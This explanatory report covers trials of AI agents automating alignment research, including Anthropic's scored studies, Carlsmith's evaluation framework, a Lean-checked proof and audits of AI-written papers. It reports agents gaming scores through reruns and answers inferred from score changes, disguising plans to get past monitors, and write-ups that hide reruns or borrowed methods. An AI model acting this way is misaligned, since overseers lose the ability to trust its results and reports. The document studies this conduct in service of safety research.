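| OpenAI | Well-defined research tasks now; a broader research role, including alignment, by March 2028 | People who judge results and decide on deployment; chain-of-thought monitoring; tests of alignment methods | How to reach full recursive self-improvement safely; how to keep models monitorable; how values generalise |
| Anthropic | Almost all research code, most reading of transcripts and many standard experiments now; human-level alignment research later | Scores such as PGR; automated auditing; experts reading the work; repeated replication | Hard fuzzy tasks; aligning models whose actions people no longer understand |

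## How well have automated researchers done when a score decides?

Anthropic ran two studies in 2026 in which Claude agents did alignment research on problems with a numerical score. In the April study, the agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. In the August study, they trained models to stop ten kinds of misbehavior. In both studies, the agents scored higher than the people they competed with, and some of the agents cheated.

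### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, took up weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of the first paper by OpenAI's Superalignment team. It used a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, as the teacher and a model about eight times its size, Qwen3-4B-Base, as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI's student models had usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on this kind of task.

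Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in an isolated workspace where it could think up methods, write code and train models. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could download each other's code. The correct answers to the test questions stayed on a remote server, so an agent had to submit its predictions to get a PGR. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents found a method with a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

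That is a large improvement at a low cost, but the comparison favored the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents had.

People also helped the agents by choosing the problem and the score, and by giving each agent a vague direction to start from, such as reweighting the training data. Agents without such directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's news post about the study, reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance did harm, because agents given a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full experiments instead of first testing an idea on a small scale.

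### One of the methods, step by step

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. All five estimate which of the teacher's labels, or which training examples, to trust most. One of the simplest first trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then trains it on all of them with smaller adjustments. This method has a PGR of 0.68.

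Another method, called EM Posterior, has a PGR of 0.78 and works like this:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders of the two answers. Record how strongly it leans each time.
2. For each pair of answers, note how confident the teacher was, how strongly the student leaned, how much its leaning varied, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Estimate from these features how often the teacher is wrong on pairs like this one. This doesn't require correct answers, because the program looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
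4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's leaning to get a probability that each answer is the better one.
5. Train the student on these probabilities. Then use the trained student's opinions to estimate the teacher's errors again, and recalculate the probabilities. Do this step twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right about 60% of such pairs, the chance that A is better becomes

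(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61,

so the student's opinion wins. If the teacher is right about 90% of such pairs, the chance falls to about 0.21, and the teacher's opinion wins. The method can only work well if the untrained student already has useful opinions about the answers.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, in which the student judges whether a solution to a maths or programming problem is correct. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. This method relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

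They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

The news post and the technical post differ on which method this was. In the news post, Anthropic says it tried the agents' most effective method. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues say it was EM Posterior, one of the agents' top-performing ideas, which scored well below the best PGR of 0.97. If the technical post is right, nobody has reported trying the best method on a production model, so the null result is weaker evidence against that method than the news post implies.

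Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew. They had asked it only to pick one of two answers by giving a single letter, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Letting the model reason first might have helped, but they hadn't tried this. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents work with. This is a serious problem for the plan to automate alignment research, which needs methods that still work on the next, more capable model.

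### How a test became a tuning set

The agents found many ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents grouped solutions by which model seemed to have written them, or ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random numbers, kept the luckiest and built on it. Others worked out correct answers from small changes in the score.

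Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the datasets difficult to game, but none of them predicted any of these hacks. When they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, though any hacks that nobody noticed would not have been disqualified.

Some of the shortcuts also passed a test that should have exposed them. The held-out test questions included some that were harder than the training questions or came from a different source. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code datasets did well on these too, presumably because these questions contained the same patterns.

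Another weakness of the main test was that the agents could adjust their methods to it, which a held-out test is supposed to prevent. They never saw the correct answers, but they could ask for a score as often as they liked, and they used the scores to decide what to keep. If an agent submits 100 equally good versions of a method, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 0.03, the best score will be about 0.075 too high on average. The agent's reported result therefore improves even though it has learned nothing about weak-to-strong supervision.

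Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between versions. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. In 2023, Leike had suggested an even stricter limit of one pass-or-fail verdict a week.

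Luck is very unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the 0.94 on maths is good evidence that the best method's improvement is real. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

### Ten failures and a geometric mean

The August study was closer to the everyday work of an alignment team. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

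Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the research literature. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the result to a separate evaluator. It then shared its score and code with the other agents. The agents could not train the model on benchmark questions, or have Claude or any larger model write examples of good behaviour for the small model to copy.

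Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the data and why it expected the method to work. The system froze the paper before there were any results. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. This stops an agent from inventing a rationale once it knows the score, but not from trying many methods and keeping the best.

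Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, much like PGR. The evaluator combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, or 40%.

An ordinary average would be about 57%. If the third benchmark didn't improve at all, the overall score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by working only on the easy benchmarks.

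The best methods improved all ten behaviours, by very different amounts. The table uses the results in the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best agent method | Human ideas tested | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
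| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | none | – |
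| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | none | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | none | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements carried over. For each failure, they had held out a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark all ten times. The researchers then ran further tests on whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. It still helped when they applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor makes up its own scenarios, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure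 and at almost every conversation length.

This is much better evidence than the April study had, because nobody selected methods by their Petri results. But these tests were still fairly close to what the agents had practised, because each held-out benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the practice ones. The deception benchmarks, for example, cover lying under pressure, which the researchers consider a different mechanism from lying on instruction. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on.

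A better benchmark score also didn't always mean a better audit result. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner did better, scoring 2.1 to the middle method's 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they pose this as an open question. One possible explanation is that the agents' later work mostly improved the benchmark scores and did little for behaviour in general.

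### What the capability check let through

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general ability too much. They measured that ability with 300 general knowledge questions, 200 grade-school maths problems and 200 tasks that required following instructions exactly. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these sets was entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, the intervals were wide enough that a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points on a set and still pass.

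The winning methods probably made the models worse at following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 studies. The maths score also fell by 10 points for the method that reduced reward hacking. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

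### Twenty-eight researchers

For comparison, 28 people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

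The size of the agents' lead depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average across all the human ideas was 20%. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

The researchers also had no chance to see a score and try again. This matters a lot with a geometric mean, because one benchmark that doesn't improve brings the whole score to zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the only idea for power seeking failed the capability check. A person who saw such a result might well fix it in an afternoon. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look somewhat better than it is, for the same reason as in April. On six of the seven failures, the agents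 needed about 3 to 15 hours to beat the best human idea, so their first attempts were no better than that idea.

Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. In that division, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while they paid people $150 an hour. At those prices, agents could be very useful even if their individual ideas were worse.

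People's ideas also didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and both groups reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. One possible reason is that the August agents began with a literature survey, so they already had plenty of ideas.

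### A weaker model trains a stronger one

One experiment in the August study resembles a step of the plan. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

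The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But that procedure must cover far more than ten kinds of failure, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 had also spent the 60 hours optimizing for the same kind of audit score that the researchers used for the comparison.

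The result is encouraging for a small step between models, and people didn't have to write the training data. It is less informative about how a developer would decide that the trained model is safe to use. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the improvements in their experiments would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training Hubinger and Pachocki worry about.

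### Attempts to cheat

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark while trying to avoid the monitor's attention. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approves methods. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result.

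The 2.4% is the rate of cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent optimizing harder for a high score could tamper with the scoring or hide that it had selected lucky runs. There were only eight attempts to mislead the reviewer, but they were deliberate concealment, which Leike thought would make checking hardest.

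### How the claims changed

Chen and colleagues first claimed in their title that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures". In the later version, they removed "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people already know how to measure.

The abstract of the first version said the methods worked while "preserving general capability". Chen and colleagues changed this to "largely preserving" in the web version, which kept the old title, and the later paper uses the same wording. Its abstract also specifies that the human researchers proposed "one-shot" methods.

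They also corrected a more basic point. In the first version, they wrote that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. They later changed this to say that benchmarks chosen in advance replace open-ended human judgement. The new wording is more accurate, because people still choose the benchmarks and AI judges grade some of the answers. However, Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the drops in instruction-following.

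The studies are good evidence that agents can improve a behaviour when people already have several decent tests for it, but they have little bearing on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Agents couldn't try 150 methods against such a failure in two days, so alignment research might speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

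### Did checking take less time?

Wen and colleagues wrote that they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This is probably the most direct support from a trial of automated alignment research for the premise that research is easier to check than to do. The claim is believable, because someone who knows the field can follow the five steps of EM Posterior in minutes but would need much longer to come up with them.

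But Wen and colleagues published no timings, and they were comparing their checking with work they hadn't done. The remote scorer also did the hardest part of the checking. The PGR it computed measured how well a method worked on the test, so a person reading the method mainly had to understand it and make sure it didn't cheat. Wen and colleagues' statement is about the agents' solutions, so it presumably leaves out the time they spent building the datasets, discovering the hacks and patching the system. They also had to run the experiment to learn whether a method would work on Sonnet 4, because they couldn't tell from understanding it.

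The August study had far more to check. Reading its 1,601 methods at 15 minutes each would have taken a person about 400 hours. Chen and colleagues concede that the agents produce more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so the team relied on short papers and AI monitors.

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, had more trouble. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, they describe teams of four to six Claude agents that worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions per run. In one run, the agents had to teach a model some made-up concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The Arcadia researchers then copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked the copies what they were doing. One agent had abandoned its own experiment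 to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to take advantage of the noise.

The cheating didn't spoil the run, but the researcher missed it at first. The team reports that people who read the logs often form a biased or incorrect impression. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as a run went on. These are case studies from one team, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that Wen and colleagues' experience may not be typical, even for research with a score.

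### Is designing evaluations now the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues concluded that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Anthropic is more cautious in its news post, saying that this "could" happen and noting that most alignment problems are much less neat than the one it chose.

The August study has some of the best evidence for this claim. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also did well on their own benchmark, but on average the winning methods barely changed results on others. The agents were equally capable in all these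 experiments, so much of the difference between useful and useless methods came from the choice of benchmarks.

In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving ten behaviours at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission scored 48, but the winner scored less than 22. The researchers rejected every submission that scored above the winner because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. They had expected this and built a check for it. Without the check, the submission with the highest safety score would have won, even though it made the model less helpful.

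Evaluation can be the bottleneck even though verifying the agents' work was quick, because people build an evaluation once and then use it on hundreds of methods. An evaluation that took weeks to build can still check each method quickly. But a fault in the evaluation also affects hundreds of methods, and agents that search for high scores are likely to find it.

Agents may also be able to help design evaluations. In another Arcadia Impact run, agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. The test was so easy that they got the top score almost at once. They then built harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. The team considered this by far its most successful run, and the agents did much the same when the team repeated it. People would still have to judge whether the agents' tests measure the right thing.

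## What happens when no score can settle whether the research is right?

Anthropic's agents could submit a method and get a score back, but no comparable score exists for an argument that a model's good behaviour will carry over to its successor. Carlsmith's 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers how people could judge such work when an AI produces it, and which kinds of research they should automate first.

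### Judging research by where it came from

People can evaluate work by examining the work itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by examining whatever produced it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. His example is a string theory textbook written by professors. A physicist could check its accuracy by working through the derivations. A reader who can't follow them could still find out how good the professors' earlier work was and whether other physicists had read the drafts.

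For an AI researcher, the process question is mostly whether it generalises from work that people can check to work they can't. Carlsmith thinks evidence could come from experiments on how models behave in new situations, and from tools that show what happens inside them. He imagines developers training a system to imitate a trusted researcher called Bob. If they had good evidence that it would keep working as Bob would, they could use its research even on questions whose answers they couldn't judge. Nobody knows whether this would work, but researchers could study it experimentally.

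Honesty alone would not be enough, because people can have no idea what to think of a result even if nobody is trying to fool them. This is one of the failures Carlsmith describes, and he calls it "cluelessness".

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by what people use to evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they judge the results by a measurement, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment research is like this, including work to improve weak-to-strong generalisation or to make models less sycophantic.

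Normal science also uses measurements, but scientists have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and what to try next. They often disagree, but further experiments often settle the matter. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like this. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating it because people have a good record of evaluating science. The record is weaker in fields where experiments are difficult. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

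In conceptual research, people can only evaluate a claim by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism, and parts of alignment, such as accounts of how AI could become dangerous, overall strategies, and proposed methods that nobody can test yet. People have a much worse record in this kind of research, with disagreements that last for generations. Carlsmith worries that people won't be able to tell how good AI's conceptual research is. He doesn't assume it will be bad, since he finds current models decent at philosophy, and they don't have to wait for experiments.

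Research counts as conceptual in this sense only if no test is available by the time someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could check its predictions, so Carlsmith would not count it. Researchers proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, when models could not yet argue well enough to try it properly, but they can now run experiments on it. More alignment questions may become testable as models improve. Whether the next model is safe will be harder to test in time, because developers want the answer before they use the model.

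### Experiments first

Carlsmith's proposed route follows from this division:

1. Automate the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal proof, at the level of top human experts.
2. Use a very large amount of this research to improve the ways people evaluate AI, including scalable oversight, interpretability and tests for scheming.
3. Use the improved methods to automate conceptual research safely.

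In the second step, AI researchers might compare hundreds of forms of debate to find which lead judges to the right answer. Carlsmith also expects help from outside alignment. Companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases also need to evaluate its work, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve the same problem. But mistakes in those fields may be less dangerous, and the solutions might not arrive until AI has begun to improve very quickly.

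The route could fail at several points. Debate experiments usually need questions with known answers, and a method that works on those may not work when experts disagree about what a good answer is. Researchers might also find that even the best oversight methods don't help much with difficult work. They would then have to rely on evidence about the process, such as findings from interpretability.

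Developers might also need conceptual advances before they can build the first trustworthy AI researcher. If people couldn't make those advances alone, they would need help from the kind of system they were still trying to build. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of the conceptual work themselves. But he acknowledges that any argument for trusting the first AI researcher is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. So this approach lets people postpone most of the conceptual work, but they have to get that estimate right at the start.

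Scheming makes this harder, because a scheming AI researcher might deliberately produce misleading research. Its good behaviour in tests would also be poor evidence of honesty, so people would have to depend almost entirely on checking its output. Carlsmith considers using such a system very dangerous and would first look for another plan. If developers used one anyway, he would want them to do so only temporarily, and he would be more hopeful about work that experiments or proofs can check.

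He is also very worried about ordinary shortages. Alignment is a young field with few experts to give feedback and few examples of excellent work to learn from. Developers might not put in enough effort, chips or time, as OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team suggests.

### Who chooses the number?

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work slightly differently, into direct alignment work, empirical research and conceptual research. Direct work is engineering to make a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Empirical research studies what makes systems more aligned, given some idea of what "aligned" means. Conceptual research improves that idea and includes deciding how to measure alignment.

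This puts benchmark design in the conceptual category, even though the people who run experiments usually design the benchmarks too. Cotton-Barratt agrees that running experiments and designing benchmarks are closely connected in practice, and says the benchmark is often the hardest part. But the two are likely to be automated at different times. An agent trying to reduce deception on a benchmark can see after each attempt whether the score improved. It would have no similar signal when designing a better benchmark for deception, because a higher or lower score doesn't show whether the new benchmark measures deception better.

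Anthropic's scored experiments fit this description well, since people chose the benchmarks and agents improved the scores. They also show a difficulty with Carlsmith's route, because the empirical research he wants to automate first depends on conceptual decisions about what to measure. People can make those decisions for now, but thousands of agents would need many more good benchmarks than people have built so far.

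Cotton-Barratt doesn't think speeding up the automation of empirical alignment research is a priority, because this automation requires nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research and so will probably happen anyway. He would rather prepare for it by working out which numbers the agents should try to improve. He also suggests that developers may be better at making systems aligned than at measuring how aligned they are. In that case, pushing up the best available score could produce a worse system than following the training process that seems most sensible.

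### What a proof checker settles

Checking can work very well when everyone agrees on what counts as success, as in mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

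The theorem concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*, and permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For a larger grid, each quantity combines one product for every way of picking entries so that each row and column contributes exactly one. The determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds them all. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

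A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. Leike imagined this kind of checker in 2022. It is output-focused evaluation at its best, because nobody has to trust the author or even understand the proof.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the claim they meant to prove. If the definition of "polynomially many" accidentally allowed only *n*² operations, Lean would accept a proof of a much weaker result. They also need to confirm that the proof adds no unusual axioms and has no gaps. This is manageable for VP ≠ VNP because the definitions are short and complexity theorists have used them for decades.

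Lean also can't determine whether a theorem matters. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow made that judgement in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), where he called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Most alignment claims would leave far more to judgement. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of honesty or scheming, and Carlsmith considers formal methods less central to alignment research than experiments. Formal proof could still reduce how much people have to check. If an automated researcher could write part of a safety argument in Lean, people would need to judge only that part's definitions and assumptions.

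### Two unpublished questions

Reviewers of most AI research have nothing like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do such research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the submissions could judge the results because they had spent months on the same questions.

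One question, closely related to alignment, is whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. A model's personality can affect how likely it is to reward hack. The other question is how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. It could start other agents to help and get feedback from several AI reviewers.

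The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the original authors'. But the original authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Both scores were clear rejections, and the authors were confident or certain of their assessments.

The paper on the alarm shows why rerunning experiments isn't enough. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from experience that those particular signals don't work, so the experimental results were right. The agent had supplied code to reproduce them, but a reviewer who only reran it would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in what the agent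 concluded from the results.

Nguyen also noticed that the paper's proposed alternative was very close to existing methods, and that two parts of the paper gave different descriptions of it. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found that the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. This could make the agent's control over the models' personalities look better than it was.

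AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed better experiments or a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

This is some evidence for the verification premise, since AI systems could find faults in research that similar systems couldn't fix. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The assistant also rated the papers too highly, mostly giving a "weak reject" when the experts thought they deserved worse.

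The human reviews are encouraging too, but they give little evidence of how much time checking saves, because both reviewers had already done the research. Kirgis and colleagues write that this kind of grading takes experts days, which is why they studied only two papers. Someone new to the topic might have needed longer, or might not have recognised the older methods.

The results also warrant caution because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers who led the study were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents. That makes a fault in their original setup less likely, but the study is still very small.

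### An improvement that wasn't there

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Owen (2026) reports the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise them in an article with the same title. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen it. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a method that beat a strong existing one.

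This task had a score, but Epoch's researchers couldn't rely on it alone to judge the result. On a generous assessment, Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that didn't come from Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

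Both models had inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own at all. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were. Their reasoning showed that they had borrowed from existing work, which the write-ups barely acknowledged.

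Epoch's researchers found much of this by reading the agents' reasoning and comparing it with their reports. In Carlsmith's terms, they needed to look at the process as well as the output. The write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader who checked only whether each sentence was accurate could easily have got the wrong impression. This also shows why OpenAI wants to keep its models' reasoning readable. Without it, the researchers could still have found the repeated runs in the logs, but they would have had more trouble telling whether the models understood what they were doing.

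Fable 5's score may underestimate what Anthropic's technology can do because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method. Neither matched it. Astra got the highest score by starting from a partial version of the published method, but left this out of its report.

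Newer models will probably do better. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in a METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Still, when Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

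### Papers that don't match their files

Two larger studies give some idea of how often AI-written papers misreport the work behind them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write 39 papers on topics across computer science. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code, logs and results.

| Agent and model | Paper doesn't match its files | Fake or incorrect references | Too little experimental evidence |
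|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Some papers reported numbers that differed from the saved results. Others described experiments the agent had never run or methods it had never used. Codex was the most accurate of the three, partly because it attempted less; many of its papers were openly small pilot studies.

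An automated reviewer without access to the files gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above its estimate of 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR. When AI agents reviewed the papers with the files open, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. Part of this drop could come from using different reviewers, but the mismatches explain why the files matter. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

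In the other study, *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report on their own automated research system, also called FARS. They ran it for 417 hours, during which it wrote 166 papers on AI, including 13 on AI safety and alignment. Volunteers with reviewing experience then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. The reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw results, and had to look for fabricated results, invented citations and similar problems.

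The volunteers reported such problems in 39 papers, or 28%. Only 18% of the reviews gave a score high enough for acceptance. The problems were mostly in papers that reviewers disliked. Of the reviews with the lowest score, 43.5% reported an integrity problem, compared with 2% of those with an accepting score. The better papers may have been more honest, or reviewers may have looked harder for problems once they thought a paper was bad.

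Reviewers were also less confident when they liked a paper. Their average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 for papers they gave the lowest score and about 3.5 for those they would accept. This is awkward for the plan to automate alignment research, because a developer can tolerate rejecting a good paper now and then but has to be confident about the research it accepts.

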